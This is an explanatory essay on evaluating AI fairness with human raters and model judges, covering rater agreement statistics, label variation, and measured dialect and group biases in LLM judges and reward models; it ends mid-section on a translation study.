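Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gathered far more ratings per text than usual for *DICES Dataset*, so that researchers could compare groups of raters. The texts are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller of two sets, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, with 21 to 25 each in the Asian, Black, Latine and white groups and 13 who were multiracial. In the larger set, 173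 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. A panel of three drawn at random from the 104 raters would have no Black member 47 per cent of the time, and a panel of five would have none 28 per cent of the time. Panels this small can't show whether Black raters see a conversation differently, and a reader can't tell from the agreement figure that anyone is missing.

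Aroyo and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed within each racial group. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The choice of statistic therefore affects which group looks most consistent, and the most consistent group doesn't necessarily have the best labels.

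In a later analysis of the same data, Narayanan found that demographic groups differ in how bad a conversation must be before they call it unsafe, and not in which conversations they flag. This qualifies the idea that the groups see different problems. Suppose two groups rank 100 conversations identically, but one flags the worst 30 and the other the worst 45. They agree on 85 per cent of the conversations and have a kappa of 0.69. A judge's ranking would fit both groups equally well, but the share of unsafe conversations would be 50 per cent higher for the stricter group. Narayanan mentions the result in passing and gives no figures. Because it concerns demographic groups, it does not contradict the evidence that raters' politics change which posts they find toxic.

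The largest cross-country collection among these is *D3CODE* (2024), for which 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions rated how offensive texts were. Each country had about 205 participants on average. *D3CODE* argues that people disagree about offensiveness because of their moral values as well as the norms of their society. If so, an evaluator who recruits one rater per country still has to ask how typical each rater's values are.

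### One judge, two reliable panels

Two panels of raters can each be internally consistent even when their scores are barely related to each other. Narayanan compared the judge's scores with those of three experts and five crowdworkers on 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had produced from the same 100 news articles. Across coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the judge's scores tracked the experts' (0.43 to 0.61) but not the crowdworkers' (0.03 to 0.07).

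The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, which suggests that they did not answer carelessly. One crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The crowd's average score had a reliability of about 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' average. Correcting for the noise in the crowd's scores leaves the judge's average correlation with them at about 0.04.

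A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the same model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

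The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article instead, which suggests they reflected something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Such ratings are useless for comparing systems, even if they are reliable.

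The cause of the gap between the experts and the crowdworkers is unknown. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores the second time, while the crowdworkers rated them once and anonymously. Narayanan found that neither the length of the summaries nor a general impression of quality could account for the gap, and the data do not show which panel was right. Both panels were judging summaries, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far two panels would differ on fairness.

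Few evaluators could repeat this check on their own data. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate judges, and only SummEval allowed the comparison for individual texts. Others had a single pool of raters or did not record who gave each label.

### When the judge has to know the culture

For some texts, the right raters are people who know enough to spot a mistake. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 199 illustrated stories that language models wrote about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities, called culture representatives, scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted its life and customs. Five model judges scored the same stories with the same rubric.

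An intraclass correlation measures agreement among the representatives. It is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another.

| Community | Agreement among representatives | Judges' correlation with their average score |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
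| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The Luo representatives agreed with each other about as well as the AmaXhosa representatives did, so noise in the human scores can't explain why the judges' scores tracked one group's closely and the other's hardly at all. With only about 40 stories per community, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.56, and one of 0.87 with a true value from 0.77 to 0.93. The gap between the Luo and AmaXhosa results is therefore real, but the gap between the Kikuyu and AmaXhosa results may be partly due to chance.

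The representatives gave the Xichangana stories an average of 24.5, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The correlations hide this gap, which is the larger problem. The representatives' low agreement is also misleading, because they agreed that almost every story was poor, which the judges missed. Their scores therefore varied little, and the remaining differences between them weighed heavily in the statistic. Subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score would not fix the problem, because two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points too low.

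The representatives noticed some plain errors. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food, and a panel without a Xhosa speaker could pass that story unanimously. Other objections concerned manners. A Xichangana representative said that nobody wears a hat to a hospital consultation because it shows disrespect. Other members of the community might disagree, and a panel of about four people can't show how widely the community shares this view.

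In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had seven language models explain aspects of the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, such as proverbs, kinship and funeral customs. Each answer was two to four sentences long. A linguist who speaks Igbo natively and a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each scored 1,238 of these answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria, three of which appear below.

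| Criterion | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 59.8% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Language quality | 90.9% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit with the situation | 22.1% | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.56 |

Gemini agreed with the linguist on 59.8 per cent of the cultural accuracy scores, but a judge that gave every answer a 0 would have agreed on at least 94 per cent, because the linguist's average score was 0.05. On one answer in eight, either Gemini or the linguist gave a 0 and the other gave a 2. On fit with the situation, by contrast, Gemini ranked the answers much as the linguist did but scored them about 0.8 points higher, so the rank correlation is high and exact agreement is low.

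Gemini may have lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When it answered the questions itself, the linguist gave full marks for cultural accuracy to only 26 per cent of its answers. Judging language quality requires fluency, which Gemini has, and agreement on that criterion was close to perfect. An evaluator who validated the judge on language quality and then used it to score cultural accuracy would have been badly misled.

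The study's weak point is that one linguist supplied all the human scores. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the judge's errors from one rater's bias. The linguist also gave each answer matching scores for accuracy and a fourth criterion, richness of cultural detail. Uzor and colleagues argue that detail is worthless when it rests on a false premise. The linguist may also have treated the two criteria as one question, and a second rater could have helped to settle whether that happened.

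A study of India had more raters and also found that model judges were more lenient than people. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven small models rewrite American school maths problems for Indian readers, for example by changing names and foods. Two model judges gave each model's rewrites an average score of 2.7 to 3.6 out of 5 for cultural relevance. Five people from different regions of India gave averages of 0.75 to 2.68 on a sample of the same rewrites. Both judges, one of which was Mistral 7B itself, ranked Mistral 7B first, whereas the people ranked it fourth.

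The five people did not agree closely either, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the model. They came from different regions, but all were research students with university degrees. An agreement figure can't show whether their regional diversity or their similar education matters more for the task.

### When the authors are the raters

Some bias studies use their own authors as the human panel. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, two of the paper's authors, who work at Enkrypt AI, checked the judge. Their kappa with the judge was 0.79 on whether a reply contained a stereotype, and their overall kappa with each other was 0.87. The paper does not report whether they could see the judge's labels while they worked.

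The judge had instructions to go by "common societal perceptions" of each group. The authors' agreement with it shows that they and the judge apply this phrase in much the same way. But perceptions differ between societies, and the study covers caste, accents, religion and party politics, among other subjects. In a separate check of 200 labels, two authors disagreed with the automated labels mostly on borderline cases about health and politics, where, according to the paper, stereotypes are less universal. Raters from the groups in question might have disagreed on other cases.

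Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon (2026) took more precautions in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They gave language models pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked either who was likely to be chosen or who should be. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then recorded whether each reply favoured the candidate from the privileged group, favoured the one from the marginalised group or treated them equally. One author labelled 720 replies without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.978. A second judge, an OpenAI model, agreed with the first with a kappa of 0.985.

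Hiding the labels prevents one kind of false agreement, because people who see another rater's score may move towards it. In SummEval, the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 after they had seen one another's scores. Some of that rise may come from corrected mistakes and some from conformity, and we can't tell from alpha how much each contributed.

Blinding of this kind does not remove the author's expectations. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator knew the hypotheses, which could have influenced the labels. Their task left little room for such influence, because it is usually clear from reading a reply which candidate it favours. The author and the judge disagreed on only nine replies, and they named opposite candidates on only two of those. Blinding matters more when annotators decide whether a story contains a stereotype, because expectations have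 more room to influence that judgement.

Authors also know what they meant by their own rubric, so they are good raters for checking whether a judge follows it as intended, but not whether it captures unfairness. Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment of equally qualified candidates as the right outcome, while noting that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate. An outside rater who knew neither the labels nor the hypotheses would still have to apply that definition, and would have blind spots from their own background.

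Even correct labels can lead to a wrong conclusion about bias. In the main tests, the privileged candidate always came first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose whom to hire and did pick someone, its choices scored 0.68 on a scale from −1 (always the marginalised candidate) to 1 (always the privileged one). The researchers then reversed the order to separate the effect of being listed first from the effect of demographics. Being listed first accounted for 0.80 and demographics for −0.11, a slight preference for the marginalised candidate. The near-perfect agreement between the author and the judges did not reveal this, because they were all labelling choices that the order had already influenced.

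## What if no single fairness rating is correct?

The arithmetic of shared errors assumes that each reply has a correct label that raters can miss. A serious objection is that unfairness may depend on people's judgments, just as a word is an insult because speakers of the language take it as one. A reply may be demeaning because the people it concerns would judge it demeaning if they read it carefully and knew the background. Agreement in the right population would then be the standard, and it would make no sense to ask whether that population was mistaken. *Position* (2026) extends this idea to labelled data in general, stating in its full title that every ground truth is a human construction.

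The objection is plausible for some of what fairness scores cover, such as how hurtful a phrase is to a community, which depends on how its members react. It is not plausible for whether a bank card comes with a mental-health programme, which doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Even for hurtful phrases, the objection is about what well-placed people would judge, and an agreement figure reflects only the judgments of the few people who were asked. In the earlier example, the two outsiders who missed the coded insults agreed perfectly, so any argument that they were the wrong people to ask has to rest on something other than agreement.

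### Three positions on correctness

An evaluator may believe that a correct answer exists and that raters can miss it. This view suits claims that a reader can check, such as whether a chatbot suggested a lower salary to women than to equally qualified men. Agreement among raters is then evidence, but not proof, that their answer is correct.

A rating may be correct only relative to a stated community or policy. "Offensive" could mean offensive to adult speakers of Xhosa, or in breach of a platform's published rules. If the standard is a community's judgement, wide agreement among its members makes the label correct, but a small panel can still misreport that judgement. If 60 per cent of a community would call a reply unfair and the rest would call it fair, a random panel of five will return a majority for "fair" 32 per cent of the time. If the standard is a policy, agreement shows that raters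 read the rules the same way, but they may all have missed the same exception.

Several ratings may also be reasonable at once. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two causes: an instruction can be ambiguous because it leaves out context, such as the speaker's intent, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Suppose a story calls a nurse "she" without otherwise indicating the nurse's sex. One rater may see a stereotype and another an ordinary choice of pronoun, and a loose rubric permits both. If all the raters choose "stereotype", their agreement shows which reading they preferred, but not that the other was unreasonable.

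Each of these views needs a further argument before agreement among models can serve as the standard. If there is a correct answer, the evaluator has to show that the models' errors are largely independent, and the evidence on that is discouraging. If the standard is a community's judgement, models can only predict it because they are not members, and the evaluator has to test their predictions against the judgements of actual members. A company could stipulate that a reply breaks its policy whenever its model judge flags the reply, which would make the judge always right about the policy, but the company would still have to argue that breaking the policy has something to do with unfair treatment. And if several ratings are reasonable, models that habitually pick the same one will agree, but their agreement is not a reason to exclude the others.

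### Disagreement as information

If more than one rating can be right, a majority label discards information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues for keeping it. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. In one example, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent." An annotator who must label that answer yes or no could defend either choice. Plank also cites work on textual inference that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data.

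Plank wants researchers to release each annotator's labels instead of only the majority label, and to compare models' answers with the whole spread of human answers. An invented example shows why the spread matters. Ten people label five replies, and two model judges label each reply ten times. The upper rows give the share of "unfair" labels. A judge's verdict is the label it gives most often.

| Reply | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
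|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verdicts that match the majority | – | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average squared difference from the people's share | – | 0.010 | 0.164 |
| People who agree with the verdict, on average | – | 78% | 62% |

Judges X and Y match the majority label equally often, so an evaluator who kept only the majority labels could not tell them apart. But X disagrees with the majority only on reply B, where people split six to four, while Y passed reply A, which all ten people had flagged. Y is also certain about replies B and C, where people were divided.

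The last row shows what share of the population agrees with a classifier's decision, a question raised by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Even a judge that always gave the majority label would reach only 82 per cent in the example, because people disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* applied the same idea to online comments labelled for toxicity, using ROC AUC, a measure on which 1 means that a classifier separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly and 0.5 is chance. Existing models had scored up to 0.95 against majority labels. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label scored only 0.73 when each annotator's own steady opinion counted as a right answer.

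Even after matching the spread of ratings, a platform still has to keep reply B or remove it, and at least four of the ten people will object either way. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers decide openly whose objections count. Its system learns from a dataset that records who gave each label, to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that makeup, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It also shows how the jurors split and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

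Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries for a toxicity task. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in a large toxicity dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The system that predicts each juror's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody.

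The 14 per cent of verdicts that changed show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Jury learning suits an evaluator who thinks correctness depends on the community, because the allocation of seats specifies which community is meant. However, the jurors' votes are still predictions, and allotting seats by race or gender may miss much of the disagreement, because raters' beliefs can affect their ratings far more than either.

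### Carelessness and vague rubrics

A dataset that keeps every label also keeps annotators' careless mistakes. Plank accepts that separating errors from genuine variation is important and says researchers have largely overlooked the problem.

One way to separate them is to ask the same person twice. Suppose that a rater has a usual label for a reply but gives the other one with probability f. Two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the usual label, so

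share of changed answers = 2f(1 − f)

If raters change their answer on 18 per cent of repeated replies, f is 10 per cent. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues use f to estimate how many people would usually give a label. With two possible labels,

steady share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

and negative results count as zero. If f is 10 per cent and 10 per cent of raters flag a reply, slips alone could account for all the flags. If 30 per cent flag it, the estimated steady share is 25 per cent. In the toxicity data, f averaged about 12 per cent, so carelessness or indecision affected a fair number of labels but could not explain most of the disagreement on closely divided comments.

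This method counts every change of answer as noise, even when a careful rater changes their answer because both labels seem reasonable. It also misses the errors of a rater who misreads the rubric the same way every time, because that rater's answers stay consistent.

Other studies also find that raters disagree partly because each is inconsistent and partly because they have stable differences. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each rescored 60 images. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ones, while different annotators' scores correlated at 0.67. Correcting for each annotator's inconsistency raises the 0.67 to about 0.85, so roughly half of the gap between 0.67 and perfect agreement was noise, and the rest was a lasting difference between people.

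A stricter check is to have raters review their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Their reviews of their own work identified errors in 37.6 per cent of the pairs. That rate is probably unusually high because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

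Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether the annotators were approximating one shared truth or each applying their own. Disagreement should cluster on hard items if there is one truth. If truths are individual, annotators should differ from one another in lasting ways, and some pairs should regularly accept each other's reasoning. They conclude that individual truths fit the data better.

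Their figures look more mixed than that. In their model, about 40 per cent of the variation with an identified source came from the items, 49 per cent from how strict the reviewer was and 10 per cent from particular pairs of people. Strictness may reflect temperament more than interpretation, and four annotators are too few to say much about people in general. Chew and colleagues also warn that structured disagreement does not prove that several truths exist. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut, or experts may be disagreeing with novices.

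Attention checks, such as an item with an obvious answer, catch raters who are not reading, and completion times can reveal skipped texts. For this reason, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how annotators' skills develop, excluded intervals of under a minute from its timing analysis. A cut-off needs to suit the task, since an expert may correctly label a short reply within seconds.

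Changes over time can also help distinguish ambiguous text from careless labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and their kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. Throughout, they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that falls between the two. In later batches they confused all the pairs more often, which the paper interprets as a sign of "autopilot labelling". A fairness evaluator could check whether disagreement stays steady on one distinction or grows across all of them.

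A vague rubric is harder to detect with these checks, because attentive people can read it differently and stick to their readings. The evaluator can rewrite the rubric and see whether the disagreement shrinks, but it may not. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve agreement. Agreement may also rise because meaningful differences have disappeared rather than because noise has fallen, according to *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people who label videos with a model's help.

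### Selecting every reasonable rating

Most datasets record one label per person for each item, which hides whether that person thought another label was also reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the validation of model judges. The paper uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for items on which more than one rating is reasonable under the stated criteria.

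Raters can be asked for their judgment in two ways. In *forced choice*, the rater picks one option. In *response-set* rating, the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply, so there are three possible answers to whether a reply is unfair: only "unfair", only "fair", or both. Under forced choice, a rater who would have selected both has to settle on one. Some may choose "unfair" to be safe, while others may give the reply the benefit of the doubt and choose "fair".

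A single label doesn't show whether the rater also found the other label reasonable. Six of the ten people in the example above called reply B unfair. Those six may have found only "unfair" reasonable, and the other four only "fair". Or all ten may have found both labels reasonable, and six happened to pick "unfair". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels are not enough to distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what raters should choose when both answers are reasonable, for example "maybe".

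Forced choice can make a bad judge look better than a good one. Suppose people consider 20 of 100 replies clearly unfair, 40 clearly fair and 40 open to either reading, and label the open ones "fair" when forced to choose. Judge P classifies every reply as people do, but labels the open ones "unfair" when forced to choose. Judge Q treats no reply as open to interpretation and labels those same 40 "fair".

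| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people under forced choice | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement on which labels are reasonable | 100% | 60% |
| Replies removed if "unfair" is a reasonable reading (people: 60) | 60 | 20 |

An evaluator who used forced choice would pick Q. A platform that wanted to remove every reply that could reasonably be read as unfair would then leave 40 of them up.

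Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They measured how well the judges filtered out undesirable texts and estimated the share of texts with a given property. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, found that models differ widely in how they resolve open cases. When a judge had labelled a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 10 to 53 per cent across judges. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with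 the human ones. Some tasks showed no such reversal. On one set of sentence pairs, the same judge ranked first on Cohen's kappa and on the practical measure.

Comparing the full spread of forced-choice labels usually worked better than comparing majority labels, but it could still select a worse judge. On fluency, one such comparison selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The most dependable measure compared the share of people who included each label in their response sets with the share of judge runs that did, then averaged the squared differences. It worked almost as well when only 100 items had ratings in both formats and the researchers estimated the remaining response sets from forced-choice labels. An evaluator with an existing forced-choice dataset could therefore collect response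 sets for a small number of items instead of having every item rated again.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on the models' behaviour, about how often a person who rejected a label would also have found it reasonable. The results show how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does with real people. The method also assumes that when several ratings seem reasonable, all raters choose among them with the same probabilities, and it does not cover continuous scales, such as a rating from 1 to 100.

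With response sets, whoever uses the score decides how to count open cases. In the example with judges P and Q, the unfair share is 20 per cent if only clear cases count and 60 per cent if every case that could reasonably be rated unfair counts, and an evaluator could report both. However, a response set records only what its raters consider reasonable, so outsiders who do not recognise a coded insult will select only "fair".

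## How do shared rater errors distort a comparison between groups?

A fairness score is usually a difference between groups, which may be the people a text is by, about or addressed to. As with AccessEval's paired scores, an error can cancel only if it affects both groups equally. Raters who fail to recognise a coded insult make their mistakes on text about one group, so those mistakes can distort the score more than the same number spread evenly.

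### A false gap and a hidden gap

Suppose a judge labels replies as fair or unfair, and an evaluator compares the share it flags for two groups. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10 per cent of the replies are truly unfair in both groups, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the fair replies for group A (a specificity of 0.95) and 15 per cent for group B (a specificity of 0.85), perhaps because it mistakes some of group B's ordinary expressions for insults. In total, it flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5 per cent, of the replies for group A and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 22.5 per cent, for group B. The evaluator therefore reports a gap of nine percentage points, although the true rates are equal.

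Shared errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose that 10 per cent of the replies for group A are unfair and 20 per cent of those for group B. The judge never flags a fair reply. It flags every unfair reply for group A but only half of those for group B, because the other half use coded language it doesn't detect. It therefore flags 10 per cent of the replies for each group, and the evaluator reports equal treatment.

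Now add a second judge with the same error rates, and suppose that the two judges share four fifths of their mistakes. With 1,000 replies for each group, the results are:

| | False gap | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unfair replies (group A, group B) | 10%, 10% | 10%, 20% |
| Replies each judge flags (group A, group B) | 13.5%, 22.5% | 10%, 10% |
| Agreement between the judges, both groups pooled | 96% | 98% |
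| Cohen's kappa between the judges, both groups pooled | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of each judge, both groups pooled | 90% | 95% |

Both kappas count as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Even checking the judge against correct labels would give a good result if the evaluator pooled the groups, since a judge that misses half of group B's unfair replies is still right about 95 per cent of all replies. Reporting agreement for each group separately, as OpenAI has done, may not reveal the problem either. In the false-gap example, kappa is 0.91 for group A and 0.83 for group B.

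The size of the distortion depends on the judges' error rates, not on whether they err on the same replies. If the judges in the false-gap example erred independently, they would agree on only 82 per cent of the replies and kappa would be 0.41, but each would still report the nine-point gap. An evaluator who knew the error rates for each group could calculate the true shares from the reported ones, a method that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes for model judges.

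When unfairness is rare, false alarms distort the comparison more than misses do. If 10 per cent of texts are unfair, a ten-point drop in specificity raises the share of texts flagged by nine points, while a ten-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by one.

### African American English

The best-known example of group-dependent error concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled and researchers often used to train toxicity detectors. In one collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the other, of about 100,000, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive".

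These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong, because the tweets in the two dialects could have differed in content. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms. The smaller collection also came from a search for terms listed in a hate speech database, and that search may have picked up different kinds of tweets in each dialect.

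A classifier trained on the smaller collection looked better on African American English than on the English typical of white users. It matched the crowdworkers' labels on 94.3 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 87.5 per cent of the others. But among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive and 9.0 per cent of the rest.

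The classifier's accuracy could be so high because the crowdworkers had labelled almost all the tweets in African American English offensive. The classifier got only 5.7 per cent of these tweets wrong, so at most about 12 per cent can have had any other label. Its accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often it repeated the label "offensive".

Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would rate tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They used 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Annotators said whether the tweet could offend anyone, and their answers were scored as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 when annotators saw only the tweet and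 0.44 in each of the other two conditions.

The lower figure isn't necessarily correct, because annotators who think about race may try not to seem prejudiced. Still, the experiment shows that a panel's instructions can change its ratings of one group's language.

### Current judges and dialect

Newer studies use matched texts to avoid the question of whether the tweets differed in content. If two versions of a message have the same content, their scores should be equal, even if nobody knows what the correct score is. Any consistent difference therefore comes from an error in scoring at least one version.

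Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American English for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Nineteen models from nine developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled those versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only nine models.

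The largest gap, 77 points, was in professional tone. It is weaker evidence of error than the gap in toxicity, because many people use "professional" to mean standard English and the models may be applying that convention. Törnberg argues that the convention itself devalues the dialect and has no linguistic basis.

Törnberg concludes that switching models will not reliably remove the bias and that comparing a model's labels with human labels on a small sample is unlikely to reveal it.

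A test that only changes names could also miss a shared bias. Törnberg inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. When the dialect changed instead, all 19 rated the African American version as less hireable, by 31 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of bias that auditors can most easily see.

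A comparison of matched texts depends on how well the texts match. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied 17 reward models, which developers use to score replies when training chatbots. They used software rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of replies, into African American English. After the conversion, the models were on average 4 points less accurate at picking the preferred reply. All 17 also scored the original replies higher than the converted ones.

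On 2,365 pairs of texts from people, however, only six models scored mainstream English higher, while nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. Stilted writing may explain part of the contrast. The African American English text was the translation in the first set, whereas the mainstream text was the translation in most of the human pairs. Speakers of the dialect had rated one conversion tool's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human texts also lacked the prompts that reward models are normally given. Törnberg's texts were also produced by applying dialect features systematically, so some of the gaps there may be a penalty for unnatural text.

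The error could also be in the opposite direction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that synthetic text understates the effect of real dialect, and reports that six models tended to continue real African American English in standard English. This is only indirect evidence about how models judge text, because the test measured what they tend to write.

### Text about a group

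Sentences that differ only in the group they mention can also show whether a judge treats text about different groups alike. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detectors, and filled each one with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Four models then labelled the resulting sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95 on the full test.

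One judge, Hy4 Preview, missed about 9 per cent of the hateful sentences about women but only about 1 per cent of the same sentences about the other groups. Its overall miss rate across all seven groups was about 2 per cent, which hides this difference. DeepSeek Flash also missed more hate against women, by 4.4 percentage points. The gap was only 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap, so current judges don't all share this bias.

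The models' explanations suggest a reason, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its label. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but treated the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

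Wang and Song also found that most differences in false alarms disappeared when they compared identical sentences. Those differences had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves and which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The mix of texts in a test can therefore create a gap in false alarms even if the judge treats identical sentences alike.

In real posts, though, reclaimed slurs are part of how some communities speak. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight language-model systems with annotators from the communities concerned on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Overall, kappa between a system and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, it was close to zero or negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as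 harmful.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard was given only the text. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used WildGuard to compare how hateful different communities' posts are would count every reclaimed slur against the community that had reclaimed it.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Translation provides matched versions of text addressed to different groups. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four language models and four reward models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Professional translators produced the non-English versions. If the translations are faithful, the correct difference in scores between languages is zero.

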